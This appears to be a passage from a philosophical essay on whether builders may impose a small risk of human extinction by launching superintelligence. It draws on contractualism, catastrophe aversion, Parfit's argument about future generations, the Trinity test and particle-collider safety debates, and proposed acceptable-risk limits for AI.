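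The rule is also difficult to apply to 8 billion people at once, because some are bold and some are cautious, so we can't follow everyone's attitude. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that some people could reasonably reject the limits on risk that other contractualists propose, because those people are more cautious than the limits assume. She proposes using the population's average attitude instead. This is a practical way to set a speed limit, but people who are reasonably more cautious than average could still complain that others are gambling with their lives. Using the most cautious reasonable attitude avoids that complaint, but then the dying patient could object, because with a month left he would want the gamble even if he were very cautious.

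Buchak (2026) argued in a July talk that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens between people. Both involve deciding how much extra weight to give the worst cases. In the 2017 article, she argues that we should give more weight to people who are worse off, for much the same reason that we should be cautious on someone else's behalf. These two concerns can conflict in the five per cent case. Giving extra weight to the worst outcome counts against launching, but giving extra weight to the worst-off people may count in favour, since they include the dying.

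A more general difficulty comes from the philosopher Simon Blessenohl, who showed that respect for people's attitudes to risk can conflict with other plausible principles of social choice. An invented example shows how. Ann is cautious, with r(p) = p². Bob is bold, with r(p) = √p, so he gives a 50% chance a weight of about 0.71. A planner has to choose between two medical programmes, and the results depend partly on a coin toss:

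| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 40 years for certain | 100 years if heads, none if tails |
| Programme B | 101 years if heads, 1 year if tails | 41 years for certain |

Ann prefers A, because the gamble in B is worth only 26 years to her. Bob also prefers A, because the gamble in A is worth about 71 years to him. But B is sure to turn out better. If the coin lands heads, B gives one person 101 years and the other 41, while A gives them 100 and 40. If it lands tails, B gives them 1 and 41, while A gives them 0 and 40. A planner who doesn't mind which of them gets the longer life must either override both their preferences or choose the programme that is certain to turn out worse.

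Pietro Cibinel finds a similar conflict between promoting people's welfare and respecting their choices, even when everyone is rational and self-interested. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* argues that Buchak's own approach sometimes recommends options that everybody would reject. These results show that respect for people's attitudes to risk can't always come first, so a cautious person needs a reason to refuse beyond her caution. The healthy child has such a reason, because she also stands to lose a normal life and could wait for better odds. The results don't show that the builders may ignore cautious people, however, because in the five per cent case everyone lives or dies together, so nobody could improve the result by swapping a cautious person's prospects for a bold person's.

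## Everyone dying together and the loss of future generations

In the five per cent case, one event decides the fate of all 8 billion people. Compare it with a second gamble, in which each person separately faces a 5% chance of immediate death and a 95% chance of a far longer life. Each person's prospects are the same in both, and both kill 400 million people on average. But in the second gamble the death toll is almost certain to fall within 100,000 of 400 million, because its standard deviation (a measure of how far a result typically lands from the average) is only

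√(8 billion × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 19,500

In the five per cent case the toll is either zero or 8 billion.

Someone who counts expected deaths has no reason to prefer either gamble, and neither does an ex ante contractualist, who looks only at each person's prospects. Many people still prefer one, either because they think it is better for everyone to share one fate or because they think almost anything is better than losing everybody.

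### The case for a shared fate

In *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009) imagine a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat with room for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that two people live and two drown, or let all four climb in, with a 50% chance that the overloaded lifeboat sinks and drowns them all. Either way, each passenger has an even chance of surviving and two people die on average. People who most want to avoid a catastrophe will draw lots, while people who value a common fate will put everyone in the lifeboat.

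The main argument for putting everyone in is that nobody then lives while the others drown. A simpler example has two people, Carla and Dan, whose lives depend on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Fair lottery | Carla lives, Dan dies | Dan lives, Carla dies |
| Favouritism | Carla lives, Dan dies | Carla lives, Dan dies |

One person dies on average in every row. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair lottery is better than favouritism, even though both produce equally unequal results, because the loser had a chance. If Carla and Dan share the same fate, their chances and their results are both equal. The philosopher John Broome thinks we can count fairness as part of how well off each person is. If so, someone who dies while others gain a thousand years suffers unfairness as well as death, and people who all die together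 do not suffer that unfairness.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has worked out how much this kind of equality might be worth. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, looks at each possible outcome and asks what level of wellbeing, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual unequal distribution. He then averages these levels across the possible outcomes. Suppose a far longer life is worth 1 and immediate death 0. One simple way to penalise inequality is to average the square roots of people's wellbeing and square the answer. The independent gamble leaves 95% of people at 1 and 5% at 0, so it is worth

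0.95² ≈ 0.90

The shared gamble with a 5% chance of killing everyone produces no inequality, because either everyone lives or everyone dies, so its value is the ordinary average, 0.95. By this measure, the independent gamble is as bad as a shared gamble with almost a 10% chance of killing everyone. The square root is only an illustration, and a milder penalty would give a smaller difference.

Fleurbaey reasons that when everybody is bound to end up equally well off, the whole population is like one person taking a risk. If the risk is in each person's interest, he sees no good reason to be more cautious on their behalf.

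A related argument counts against the independent gamble in particular. In an example from *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012), two boys will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both boys with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The other would give one boy perfect sight, worth 1, and leave the other severely impaired, worth 0.65, with equal chances for each boy. The second medicine gives each boy better prospects (0.825 on average). But Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worse off, so if she knew which boy would lose, she would choose the first medicine. Since she would choose it whichever boy it was, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose it even without knowing.

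The independent gamble resembles the second medicine. Somebody who would refuse to let 400 million named people die for everyone else's benefit can't accept the gamble just because nobody knows who will die. But as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say, their argument doesn't apply when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. With full information, the builders in the five per cent case would launch if the project was going to succeed and stop if it was going to fail, so they can't infer beforehand which they would choose.

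Grief is another reason to prefer a shared fate. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) cites an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, hardly anyone will be left to mourn. Similarly, if everyone faced an independent 5% risk of death, a person with 20 close friends and relatives would have a 64% chance of losing at least one of them. If there were instead a 5% chance of everyone dying together, nobody would grieve in either outcome.

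The president and vice president of the United States, however, avoid travelling together, because the country needs one of them to carry on if the other dies. Humanity is like Schelling's family in that people love each other, but like the government, it needs survivors to continue.

### The case for spreading the deaths out

Catastrophe aversion is economists' term for preferring the option whose possible death tolls are less spread out. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that this preference conflicts with another reasonable aim, spreading risk equally between people.

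Suppose Carla has a 1/2 chance of dying and Dan has an independent 1/4 chance. The chance that both die is

1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 = 12.5%

Now suppose a safety regulator makes the risks equal, at 3/8 each. The expected number of deaths is still 3/4, but the chance that both die is

3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64 ≈ 14.1%

The chance that nobody dies also rises, from 37.5% to 39.1%, so it is more likely that either everyone dies or nobody does. The same thing happens with any pair of independent risks, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

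Keeney assumed that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict can disappear when they aren't. For example, if Carla and Dan each die in three of eight equally likely situations, each has a 3/8 risk of dying. The chance that both die is zero if their situations don't overlap, and 3/8 if they die in the same three. Bernard and his colleagues also prove that for two people with fixed individual risks, more correlation always makes the result more catastrophic.

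Everyone has the same 5% risk in both global gambles, so a person who wanted equal chances and as little catastrophe as possible would take the independent one. Keeney's conflict between those aims doesn't arise here, but it would if the builders could protect some people. Suppose they had a shelter that was sure to save 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, if the project failed. Using it would make the risks less equal, but it would also prevent extinction. It would be strange to leave the shelter empty because it couldn't hold everyone, although people would rightly object if the builders gave the places to their friends.

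Experiments don't show that people are generally averse to catastrophes. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), by Max Hammerton and colleagues, tested Keeney's idea by asking people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified member of a group and a small independent risk of death for every member. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the group had 100 members, and 100 of the 118 participants preferred the certain death, which ruled out more than one death. But in a later replication, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. Another study asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

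Most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review support the same conclusion, but they are weak evidence about extinction because most involve fewer than 1,000 people at risk, a loss that society would easily survive. The wording of the question also strongly affects people's answers. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, most participants gambled when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the options in terms of deaths, but most played safe when they described the same options in terms of lives saved.

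There are good reasons to fear large disasters more than their expected death tolls suggest. The law professor Cass Sunstein compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, about two-thirds of the American population. The expected toll is the same, but Sunstein thinks losing 200 million people would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. This seems right, because the survivors would also lose their hospitals, food supply and government. This harm to survivors generally grows with the death toll, but it disappears if everyone dies, because no one is left to suffer it.

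Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people only because they worry that a disaster for one generation will prevent the next from existing. His own framework includes all the relevant people, including future ones if necessary, so no disaster in it can prevent a later generation from existing. But in the five per cent case, failure would leave no later generations. His argument for a shared fate therefore supports the gamble only if we first decide that future generations don't matter, or that the gamble is good for them too.

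Independent risks are also preferable for a more practical reason, unrelated to later generations. If each person's risk comes from a separate treatment, a thousand volunteers can try it first. About 50 would die if the 5% figure were right, and if 300 died, everyone else would know not to take it. People who didn't want the treatment could also refuse it. None of this is possible when the whole population depends on a single event. The comparison above excludes these advantages by assuming that the odds are known and that everyone has to take part, but the advantages matter a great deal for real technologies.

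### Killing 97% of people for certain

One critic of Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence used a similar comparison against it. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his model to stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The critic points out that his simple model, which favours launching at any risk below about 97%, would then also favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that horrible. But the critic argues that anybody who cares even slightly about the future should find a 97% chance of killing everyone even worse, because the 240 million survivors in the first case could have descendants.

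The critic also tries to remove other differences between the two cases. A lottery could choose the survivors, so that everyone had the same chance, and it could choose whole groups of families and friends, so that fewer people would be left grieving.

Bostrom replied that the simple model isn't meant to show which risks are acceptable. He also gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. Killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. And a lottery would give people equal chances but extremely unequal results, and many people care about unequal results.

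The first reason is not very convincing. Builders who launch a system that they think will probably kill everyone are doing more than allowing progress to continue. The critic's example would also be just as horrible if nobody went out to kill anyone and 97% of people died as a known side effect of a new medicine released into the air.

The second reason is better because it is the argument for a shared fate, which gives Bostrom a principled way to reject the lottery without rejecting the gamble. But it shows only that the lottery is worse in one respect. The critic can reply that extinction is worse in another, and by more.

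A lottery that killed a random 5% of humanity, 400 million people, to give the other 7.6 billion far longer lives would be an atrocity, even though it would raise everyone's life expectancy beforehand. Builders who reject this lottery but accept a 5% risk of killing everyone have to say that the difference lies in what happens to the survivors, or in knowing beforehand that people will die. They also have to explain why that difference outweighs the loss of every later generation.

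### Parfit's two wars

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for the importance of that loss in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everybody agrees that peace is the best and that killing everyone is the worst, but Parfit asks whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first, since at today's population the 99% war would kill nearly 8 billion people and the other war only 80 million more. He thought the second difference was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for a billion years, so nearly all of human history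 could still be ahead of us. The survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and continue that history, but killing everyone would end it.

Bostrom has estimated how many people this history might contain. If a billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and this continues for a billion years, the total is

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶

or 10 million billion people. A 5% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 500 trillion lives, more than a million times the 400 million expected deaths among people alive now. If possible people count equally, the five per cent case is therefore vastly worse than the independent gamble, and no plausible amount of unfairness or grief could make up the difference.

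The most common objection is that people who never exist aren't deprived of anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson thinks morality is concerned with making people happy, not with creating happy people, and concludes that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Counting possible people equally would also seem to give couples a strong reason to have as many happy children as they can, which few people believe. Defenders can answer that other considerations, such as the parents' freedom, limit any such duty. They can also say it would be odd to think nothing would be lost if humanity ended a billion years early.

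The estimate also assumes that future lives would be good, and some people worry that they might contain suffering on a vast scale.

Even if possible people count fully, the gamble might still be better for them. Suppose humanity would otherwise face a 20% chance of extinction from pandemics and wars. If building superintelligence had a 5% chance of killing everyone but would remove those other risks if it succeeded, it would raise humanity's chance of surviving from 80% to 95%. A builder who believed this could appeal to future generations as sincerely as a critic could.

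But the builder would still have to justify hurrying. If humanity could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk shortens its expected future by 10 million years. Waiting ten years to reduce the risk by one point would then be well worthwhile, unless other dangers added nearly as much risk in the meantime. Bostrom argued similarly in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that people who care about the long future should put safety far ahead of speed. The short delays in his recent model depend on leaving out later generations.

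### Dying out and no longer existing

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts opinions about extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or die early, but they disagree about whether the state that follows is bad.

On equivalence views, how bad extinction is depends only on how it happens. If everyone freely decided not to have children and lived happily until the last person died, nothing bad would have happened. If a superintelligence killed everyone, that would be the worst possible catastrophe, but only because it would have the highest possible death toll. Torres holds a qualified version of this view and still thinks we should make serious efforts to prevent extinction, because 8 billion deaths are more than enough reason.

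On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well. Parfit's view is one example, but the further loss could also be something other than happiness, such as science and art, or the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although the same refusal by one couple would be no crime.

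Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species. But most oppose killing. The philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. Most pro-extinctionists would therefore object to the five per cent case too, although they would see some good in its aftermath.

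How everyone dies in the five per cent case matters on equivalence views. Torres mentions that the last generation might suffer in a way that the victims of smaller disasters do not, because nobody could comfort them by saying that it isn't the end of the world. If everyone dies at once and without warning, nobody suffers like this, and the only bad thing about the process is death itself. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus hold that death doesn't harm the person who dies, so an Epicurean with an equivalence view would find nothing bad in a gamble that failed this way. That is a good reason to doubt the combination of views, which would also permit the painless murder of a friendless hermit in his sleep.

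People who agree that extinction would be terrible may also mean different things by "extinction". Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI. By this definition, a superintelligence that killed and replaced everyone would have committed mass murder without making humanity extinct. This would matter to someone who hopes the machines will have valuable lives of their own, but it would not help the people who were killed.

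### Why extinction might matter without counting possible people

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses contractualism to try to explain what is bad about extinction without adding up the lives of people who might never exist. She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many happy lives, end civilisation and rational life, kill or physically hurt people who already exist, and distress them in other ways. She accepts only the last two, which concern existing people, because someone who never exists can't reject a principle, and neither can civilisation itself.

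On her account, the five per cent case is wrong only because of what it does to people alive now. But the harm to them may include more than the years they would lose. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do would seem pointless if we knew that humanity was about to end. A researcher might give up looking for a cancer treatment that would take 50 years to develop, and a composer might stop writing. People living under a five per cent threat of extinction would probably not lose heart so completely, but some might abandon long projects.

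In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of capacities such as language, moral understanding, art and science. People who value a language want it to survive, but they needn't want it to have as many speakers as possible. Similarly, we can have a strong reason to ensure that humanity survives without having any reason to fill the universe with people. Frick can therefore agree with Parfit that the last 1% of deaths matters enormously, because those deaths would end humanity.

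This seems closer to what most people feel about extinction than Bostrom's arithmetic. It avoids the conclusion that couples should have more and more children, and it doesn't let 10¹⁶ possible people outweigh every interest of the people alive now. But it is hard to say how much humanity's survival is worth if we don't measure it in lives. The heart patient who would die during a delay could reasonably ask how many deaths like his we should accept to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If we count lives, we can at least give him an answer, though he won't like it.

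### How people judge extinction

Parfit was right about what most people would say. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public in Britain and the United States, and British students, to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. More than 2,500 people took part across the studies. Participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference were treating extinction as uniquely bad.

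In the main British study, different groups answered different versions of the question:

| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people but doesn't kill them | 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity has a wonderful future if it survives | 77% |

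The results suggest that people who answer the plain version mostly think about the immediate deaths. Many more agree with Parfit when nobody dies, or when the question directs their attention to what happens afterwards. This doesn't prove that agreeing with Parfit is their considered view. The reminder may have corrected an oversight, but participants may also have taken it as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

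The builders justify the danger partly by promising that superintelligence will make the future wonderful. But the last row shows that people think extinction is worse when it destroys a wonderful future, so promising a more wonderful future also means there is more to lose by rushing.

A later paper, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023) by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but they saw it as one important problem among several. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing it should be the top priority. People who rank other problems above preventing extinction could still object to a company imposing a 5% risk of it.

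### Which objections need future people

The shelter for 80 million people helps to separate the objections to the gamble. If it were certain to save them, a failed project would kill 99% of humanity, but the survivors could rebuild. If a fair lottery decided who got in, each person's risk would fall only from 5% to 4.95%, and the expected death toll from 400 million to 396 million.

Most of the objections in the earlier sections would hardly change if we left future generations out. The builders would still lack people's consent and any authority to decide for them. The risk would still be hundreds of times higher than the usual limits, and the healthy eight-year-old would still stand to lose a normal life when she could have waited for better odds. Häggström, who has some sympathy with longtermism (the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in what we do now), has come to think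 that possible future lives are "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now if an AI might kill us and everyone we love within a few years.

The shelter would weaken some other objections. If some people survived, a court could punish the builders, and engineers could learn from the disaster. These objections depend on whether anyone survives, not on any claims of the unborn. The same is true of an objection based on a parent's wish for humanity to continue, since the parent is alive now.

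The shelter almost entirely removes only one objection, that failure would destroy an immense number of future lives or end something valuable in itself. That objection also matters most in choosing between the two gambles. If only people alive now count and the odds are known, a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together is probably no worse than one that causes 400 million scattered deaths, and perhaps better. It is far worse if the survival of humanity also counts for much.

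The builders' argument from benefit is therefore less secure than the objections about consent and authority. If humanity's survival also matters, a gain in life expectancy for 8 billion people can't justify the gamble by itself. The builders would then have to show that humanity is more likely to survive if they launch than if they wait.

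## How small the risk must be

Nobody can make a project perfectly safe, so demanding zero risk of extinction would be unreasonable. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't worry about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that releasing an AI model would end civilisation, but he would certainly object to a 10% chance. An acceptable limit must lie somewhere in the enormous range between those figures.

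### Limits for ordinary hazards

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets two main thresholds. A hazard that gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, because it is tiny compared with the 1 in 100 chance of dying that people face in an average year of life. Between the two thresholds, a company may impose the risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but it must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Workers may face a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for people who have a risk imposed on them.

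Someone exposed to a hazard at the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for 40 years would have about a 0.4% chance of dying from it. The 5% case imposes more than twelve times that risk all at once.

Builders of superintelligence could reasonably reply that HSE had power stations and chemical plants in mind, none of which could cure ageing. HSE also leaves room for exceptions, and points out that electricity kills a few people every year and saves many more. But HSE bases its upper limit on risk on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and the break-even risks in life-expectancy models leave out that right.

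A limit on each person's risk isn't enough when a hazard threatens many people. A factory that exposed a million neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death would kill 100 of them a year on average. HSE therefore has a second limit, for single accidents. It regards a risk of more than 1 in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable. The figure comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

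Limits of this kind get stricter as the possible death toll rises. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that handle dangerous chemicals and since withdrawn, the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that could kill 100 people must be half as likely as one that could kill 50. If we extend the same rule to all 8 billion people, the limit is

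(1/5,000) × (50 / 8 billion) ≈ 1 in 800 billion a year

HSE did not intend the rule to be used this way, and warns that it may not suit even a burst dam. But the choice of limit matters greatly, because for a risk that kills everyone together, the second limit is 80 million times as strict as the first. It is this strict even though it gives large accidents no extra weight and only keeps the expected number of deaths the same. Some analysts want limits to tighten faster than that as the number of deaths rises, though HSE mentions research that questions the idea.

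HSE also says that some consequences may be "too extreme, however small the likelihood" for society to accept the hazard. Taken literally, this standard would rule out even crossing the street, Häggström's example, if doing so had any chance of leading to such a consequence.

A company whose risk falls between HSE's two lines has met the limit but must still spend more on safety until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth about £13 billion, because it would save 8,000 lives on average.

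### Setting fire to the atmosphere

The physicists who worried about the first nuclear test in 1945 had no such limits to consult. They feared that the bomb would heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and that the energy released would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it, mostly as radiation.

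Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared these two rates in their 1946 report. Where they weren't sure of a quantity, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they assumed the worst. They still found that losses always exceeded gains. The margin of safety shrank at extreme temperatures, but reaching those would have taken much larger bombs than anyone was then considering. They called for more work and admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled.

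The report gives no probability of catastrophe. In a 1959 magazine interview, however, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, had decided to stop if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million. Compton reportedly said that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical physicists. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In 1991, Bethe had said that physicists knew before the test that it couldn't ignite the atmosphere, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

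Bethe was probably right about the physics, so Compton's number is useless as an estimate of the danger, but it is more interesting as a limit. Kent points out that Compton never corrected the interview, so Compton presumably did think that three in a million was about the most he could accept. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. That might seem few in a war that had killed tens of millions, especially to scientists who had feared a German bomb, though Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

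The physicists settled the matter inside a secret project. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later wrote that there was no evidence they had raised it with civilian leaders. Even if their calculations were right, they were poor judges of how the rest of the world would feel about a three in a million chance of dying so that the bomb could be built.

Their successors at the same laboratory also showed that excellent physicists can get a dangerous calculation wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had ignored the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

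### The particle colliders

At the end of the century, a similar argument began over particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same until it had converted the whole Earth. Most physicists thought strangelets of this kind couldn't exist. They also had more direct evidence of safety, because the Moon has survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years.

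Two groups of physicists used evidence of this kind to work out how large the risk could be over RHIC's planned ten years. One group reasoned from how rarely stars explode and put the risk below 1 in 50 million. The other reasoned from the Moon's survival and gave several figures, the most cautious of which was 1 in 100,000. These were upper bounds, not estimates, so the true risk could have been zero.

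Kent argued that the bounds were much too weak to be reassuring on their own. With 6 billion people then alive, a 1 in 50 million risk means up to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 risk means up to 60,000. He was confident that the United States would never have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A leading physicist on the safety question at CERN, the European laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But Kent's argument needed only the modest assumption that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

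Some of the physicists' reassurances were mistaken. The group with the 1 in 50 million bound said it showed that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, so the bound would have allowed about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth at some point. The other group wrote in its first paper that a weaker bound, about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew this claim after Kent complained, and relied instead on the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

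Kent suggested a much stricter limit. British guidelines on radioactive waste allowed at most a 1 in a million chance each year of an event that might kill about five people. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the yearly risk of killing all 6 billion people on Earth would have to be below about 1 in 10¹⁵. If future generations counted too, he thought the risk should be below 1 in 10²².

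Supporters of the colliders could say that this ignores the benefits of science. Kent accepts that as partly fair, although a benefit can only justify a risk, not make it negligible. He is less impressed by the "asteroid test" that some people at the laboratories discussed, which accepts a new risk of extinction if it is smaller than the risk from a large asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that everyone now alive will die within about 120 years, but nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that natural causes kill far more.

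According to Kent, the US government authorised RHIC partly because of the report that its authors later revised, and as far as he knew, the laboratory never asked for permission again. CERN, which belongs to its member governments, started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008 after its physicists had studied the danger. In both cases the public heard that experts had found the machine safe, but nobody had agreed beforehand how safe it had to be.

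### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more basic problem. Suppose a report finds that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound, but the argument might be flawed. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

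If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One of the main safety arguments for RHIC had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The gap was that our planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people on a destroyed planet wouldn't be around to notice. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still put the risk below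 one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues thought the LHC's safety report did not settle whether the collider was safe. If we would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overconfident to assume this without an argument. Many physicists would probably disagree, since most mistakes in a report about black holes don't make black holes more dangerous. But nobody can justify extreme confidence either. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a study of the black-hole risk, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that he had overlooked something was surely greater than that.

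Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, they say, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Independent arguments can also reduce the remaining doubt. The first argument in the black-hole study was that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones, and these would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

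An AI company would find it much harder to make such a case. Suppose it had to show that a superintelligence had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that its safety argument was flawed. Even if the argument was flawed, the chance of extinction would have to be below 1 in 100,000. That may be believable for a collider, since hardly anyone can describe how the disaster would happen even if the safety report is wrong, but it is much harder to believe for a superintelligence whose makers were wrong about its goals.

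### Proposed limits for AI

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, described a "Faust parameter", named after Faust, who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. It is the highest chance of an existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, including the true theory of quantum gravity and why anything exists at all. Aaronson said his own might be as high as 2%.

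A 2% risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Knowledge for its own sake is close to what Knutsson calls a pure benefit, and it seems a poor reason to endanger other people, including a child who would rather not know.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gives a better reason for going ahead. Even before AI, he thought the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was well above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He puts the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. This argument weighs the risk of extinction against a chance of preventing it, rather than against progress in physics. But if the two chances are equal, AI doesn't improve humanity's odds of survival, and waiting for a safer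 version might.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants a far stricter limit. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as putting the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million a year. Extinction would be much worse, so he suggests a limit between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The journalist Tanit Koch reports a similar argument from him with a meltdown figure of one in a million, so the starting point isn't exact.

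Even Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is looser than it sounds. For a risk that would kill all 8 billion people now alive, it allows 80 expected deaths a year, or 800 over ten years, whereas Kent objected to 120 over ten years. The table applies each limit to this same risk, although HSE did not design its limits for this purpose.

| Limit | Largest chance allowed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
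| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2%, once | 160 million |
| HSE's upper line for an individual | 1 in 10,000 a year | 800,000 a year |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| HSE's lower line for an individual | 1 in a million a year | 8,000 a year |
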